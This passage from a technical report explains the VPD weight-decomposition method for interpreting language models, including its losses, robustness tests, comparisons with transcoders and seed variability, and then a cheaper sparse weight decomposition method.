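The remainder is whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original matrix. VPD treats it as one more part, with an importance of zero. The parts then add up exactly to the original weights, and the reconstruction losses train the remainder to be removable too.

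The importance loss encourages minimality. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of necessary parts. An exponent of 2 would not work as a sparsity penalty on activations, because replacing one latent of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 would halve the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues explained in the 2025 paper that causal importance avoids this problem. If training splits a necessary subcomponent in half, both halves are necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the loss doubles.

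### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. A test that removed all the apparently unneeded parts together could classify both as unnecessary. VPD requires the output to stay the same whichever of the unneeded parts one removes, and however much of each, so both parts count as necessary.

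The stricter test also excludes parts that have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for each training input. Each part gives the right output for its own input by itself, and has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One extra part makes the total equal the original weights. Every input then needs only one part, which is as sparse as a decomposition can be, but the parts are only a lookup table of the training data. This decomposition fails the stricter test because keeping some of the unneeded parts would spoil the output.

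Suppose that, for the coloured shapes from the start of the report, a layer copies three colour directions and three shape directions, all perpendicular and of length 1. Six subcomponents, one for each direction, do this exactly. For a red square, only the red and square subcomponents have a nonzero output, so removing any of the other four doesn't change the layer's output.

Nine subcomponents could instead copy one coloured shape each. A red square would then need only one, which would halve the importance loss. But a red square also partly activates the subcomponents for the other two red objects and the other two squares. If all nine stay in place, the output contains twice the correct amounts of "red" and "square", plus half a unit of each of the other four directions. So the nine subcomponents fail the test, although they are sparser.

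Sparsity penalties on activations favour the combined "red square" latent here. VPD's importance loss also favours combining colour and shape, but the reconstruction losses outweigh it as long as the layer's weights handle the two separately.

The requirement is also meant to let researchers explain the whole network by combining explanations of its outputs on single inputs. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should work for both.

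### Why the objective favours rarer parts

Even a rank-one subcomponent might serve two unrelated computations, one when the activation points along v and the other when it points the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. Separating the two computations would not lower the importance loss, because the network would need one of the separated parts whenever it had needed the combined one.

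The frequency loss supplies a reason. If every importance is either 0 or 1, a subcomponent that the network uses s times in a batch of text adds s × log₂(1 + s), before averaging over tokens. Here is the loss for eight uses, divided in three ways:

| Subcomponents | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One, used 8 times | 8 | 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 |
| Two, used 4 times each | 8 | 8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 |
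| Eight, used once each | 8 | 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 |

The objective therefore favours more parts, each used on fewer inputs, even when the number of parts per input stays the same. This keeps the description of each input short but makes the list of parts longer.

Splitting a subcomponent doesn't lower the combined loss if the network often needs both pieces at once. With the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the frequency loss has half the weight of the importance loss. If the network uses a subcomponent 1,000 times in a batch, splitting it into two equally used pieces lowers the combined loss only if the network needs both pieces in fewer than about 8 per cent of those uses.

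The logarithm comes from an argument about description length. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers introduces a small error each time the network uses it, so a subcomponent that is used more often must be stored more precisely. The extra bits grow with the logarithm of the number of uses. However, the loss counts these bits again at every use, as if each input were described separately. Sending every subcomponent just once would take more bits for two subcomponents than for one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the loss worked well enough in practice, but are not confident it is the best choice.

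### A language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and neuron-layer matrices, but not those that turn tokens into vectors and back. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these 9,972 (2.1 per cent) had nonzero importance at a given token.

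For comparison, singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, gives up to 768 rank-one parts for each of these matrices, or up to 18,432 in total. Nearly all of them would normally be active to some degree on every token.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place, always without the remainder. The last column shows the pretraining compute recovered, which here means the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

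| Weights in use | Validation loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of unneeded parts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents contain nearly everything the model uses. But keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23, so the parts VPD classifies as unneeded do contribute to the model's predictions. So 205 is the number of parts needed for an approximate answer. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the scores compare well with the 10 per cent for the large GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced only one layer, but caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

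Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", and another to "is" and similar verbs. In a more systematic test, a language model had to pick out which of five texts a subcomponent was not active on. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's scores were similar to those of transcoders trained in the usual way.

Some general parts remained despite the frequency loss. In the same attention layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A researcher who examined each head separately could miss that the heads share this mechanism.

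Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. Six subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. Changing the output of one made the model much more likely to complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With 10 examples, LoRA had smaller effects on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because it looked easy for their method.

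### How much removal a decomposition should survive

The researchers looked for hidden dependence on the unneeded parts by using an optimiser to search for the most damaging removals. The optimiser could alter only what the importances allowed and had to make the same choices for all 128 passages in a batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
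| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model gives the tokens the original model predicts about 2.3 times less probability than the original does, on geometric average. At 25.3, the factor is about 100 billion. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal, so VPD does not strictly meet its own definition.

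Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to improve these results, but argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. Superposition causes inactive mechanisms to add a little noise, which mostly cancels. Suppose 1,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 500 × 0.01 = 5, although no single part has a significant effect. Requiring the same removals for a whole batch makes this attack harder, because the noise differs between inputs.

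They have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should survive the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. Whether a part is necessary then depends on the purpose of the analysis as well as on the network.

The effect was large in one of their case studies, where the model predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". A search for the parts that suffice when everything else is switched off found a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial removal. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, right after the "u", a search that included adversarial removals kept 162 subcomponents.

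### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on the same model. A *per-layer transcoder* replaces one layer of neurons. A *cross-layer transcoder* has latents that read from one layer and can also write to later layers. Both used BatchTopK.

The first comparison tested feature splitting by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in use, counting those active at least once per million tokens, and neither sparsity nor reconstruction changed much. The transcoders, by contrast, used most of their latents at both sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000. VPD's objective favours parts that are active less often, but the reconstruction losses evidently prevented it from using extra capacity to keep splitting them.

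They also looked for units in a small dictionary that had several counterparts in a larger one, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This was true of 57 per cent of latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, but only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. This result is less convincing than the stable number of parts in use, because output directions in two VPD runs with different seeds have an average best cosine of only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore probably have no counterpart above 0.5, let alone several.

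The second comparison measured how much the model's loss rose when sparse descriptions replaced all four of its neuron layers. VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same level of sparsity, whether the researchers counted active units per matrix, active units per layer, or the parameters in those units. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations.

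Training the transcoders on the model's output too removed VPD's overall advantage. The result then depended on whether the transcoders received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| Method | Same kind of input as in training | The other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
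| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | As low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but did much worse under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. A third set of transcoders, each trained alone, raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing only one layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when replacing all four. VPD's consistency across conditions is good evidence that its parts follow the original computation more closely than the transcoders do.

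However, the transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's settings imply that it was trained on about 13 billion, a quarter of the number used to train the language model. More training might have improved the transcoders, but it would not obviously have made them less dependent on the kind of input.

### Different seeds, different parts

Removability rules out some decompositions but leaves more than one. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with several random seeds, matched each vector to the most similar one in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

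| Method | Average best cosine between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, output vectors u | 0.48 |
| VPD, input vectors v | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the output | 0.35 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their vectors, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. All the VPD values are well above those for untrained subcomponents, which were 0.13 for each vector and 0.01 for the whole matrix. Still, two runs do not find the same set of parts, and ordinary transcoders agree much more across runs.

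Training on the output seems to explain some of this difference, since it also reduced agreement between transcoders. Many internal changes leave a network's output the same, so the output constrains the description less than the activations do. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may be easy to train because many settings of their weights work well, and many decompositions may likewise be equally good. If so, VPD can find a small set of parts, but not a unique smallest set that the network uses.

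### Which description should be the shortest

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, while a complete mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose grouping subcomponents, again by description length. Each time the network needs any member of a group, the description grows by log₂ k bits to identify the group among k, plus α for every subcomponent in it. Larger groups mean fewer groups to list, but a reader has to examine subcomponents that a given input may not need.

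The number of groups depends on α. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents that occur together half the time should merge if α is below about 6.6. If they occur together 90 per cent of the time, they should merge if α is below about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. The figure of 9,972 is therefore a count of subcomponents, and nobody has established how many mechanisms they form.

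Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether VPD shortens the right description. Sparse dictionaries are optimized for short descriptions of activations, and VPD is optimized for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. But researchers want to understand the computation, including how the parts interact when their combined output passes through a neuron's nonlinear function. Two simple parts may interact in a complicated way, and none of the five losses measures that directly. Bushnaq and colleagues call their losses a proxy and regard a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

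Another limitation is that VPD mostly makes a yes-or-no decision about each part. The paper suggests replacing this decision with a scale, so that one decomposition could give a short, rough account of an answer or a longer, more exact one. Minimality would then be a series of trade-offs between length and accuracy rather than one number.

### Sparse factors without a selector

Training VPD's subcomponents and its large predictor takes a lot of computation. *Sparse weight decomposition*, which Yan and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is cheaper. It replaces a weight matrix W with two sparse factors:

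W ≈ AB.

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a rank-one unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries, which limits the number of connections, and minimises the error in the layer's output on a sample of text. Unlike VPD, which limits the number of parts per input, it does not learn which units a given input needs.

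Yan and colleagues first replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small. The new method came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while the other methods needed roughly a million. They then looked for the units behind four simple tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. At equal loss, the sparse units needed fewer connections than transcoder latents to reach the same performance. The advantage also appeared when they replaced one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model.

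As with weight-sparse networks, counting connections favours a method designed to have few of them. If a 3,072 × 768 matrix is the product of two dense factors with 768 units, each unit has 3,840 connections. If the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, each unit has 1,536 connections on average. Two exact but dense factorisations needed more connections for the same tasks, which confirms that the factors' sparsity matters, not just the factorisation.

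The experiments also provide little evidence about how the method compares with VPD as originally designed. That version's loss never came close enough to the original model's for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a variant that reconstructs a layer's activations. Their tests either keep a set of units and replace the rest with their averages, or replace the set and keep the rest. The tests do not require the output to be preserved under every combination of removals, so they set a weaker standard of necessity.

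In a larger test, they replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 small, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights. Errors added up across layers, giving a loss of 3.90. Further training of only the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a network trained from the start with equally few nonzero weights. Decomposition and further training used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the network trained from the start. The 21 million excludes the text used to train GPT-2 itself, so the method needs less data only when a dense model already exists.

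The method can even work from the weights alone, without any text. This version stays closer to the original matrix but predicts text less well when the factors are very sparse, because it uses some of its connections for directions that seldom occur in real activations. Yan and colleagues also warn that the units are not unique and can change with the objective, the text sample, the starting point and the number of connections allowed.
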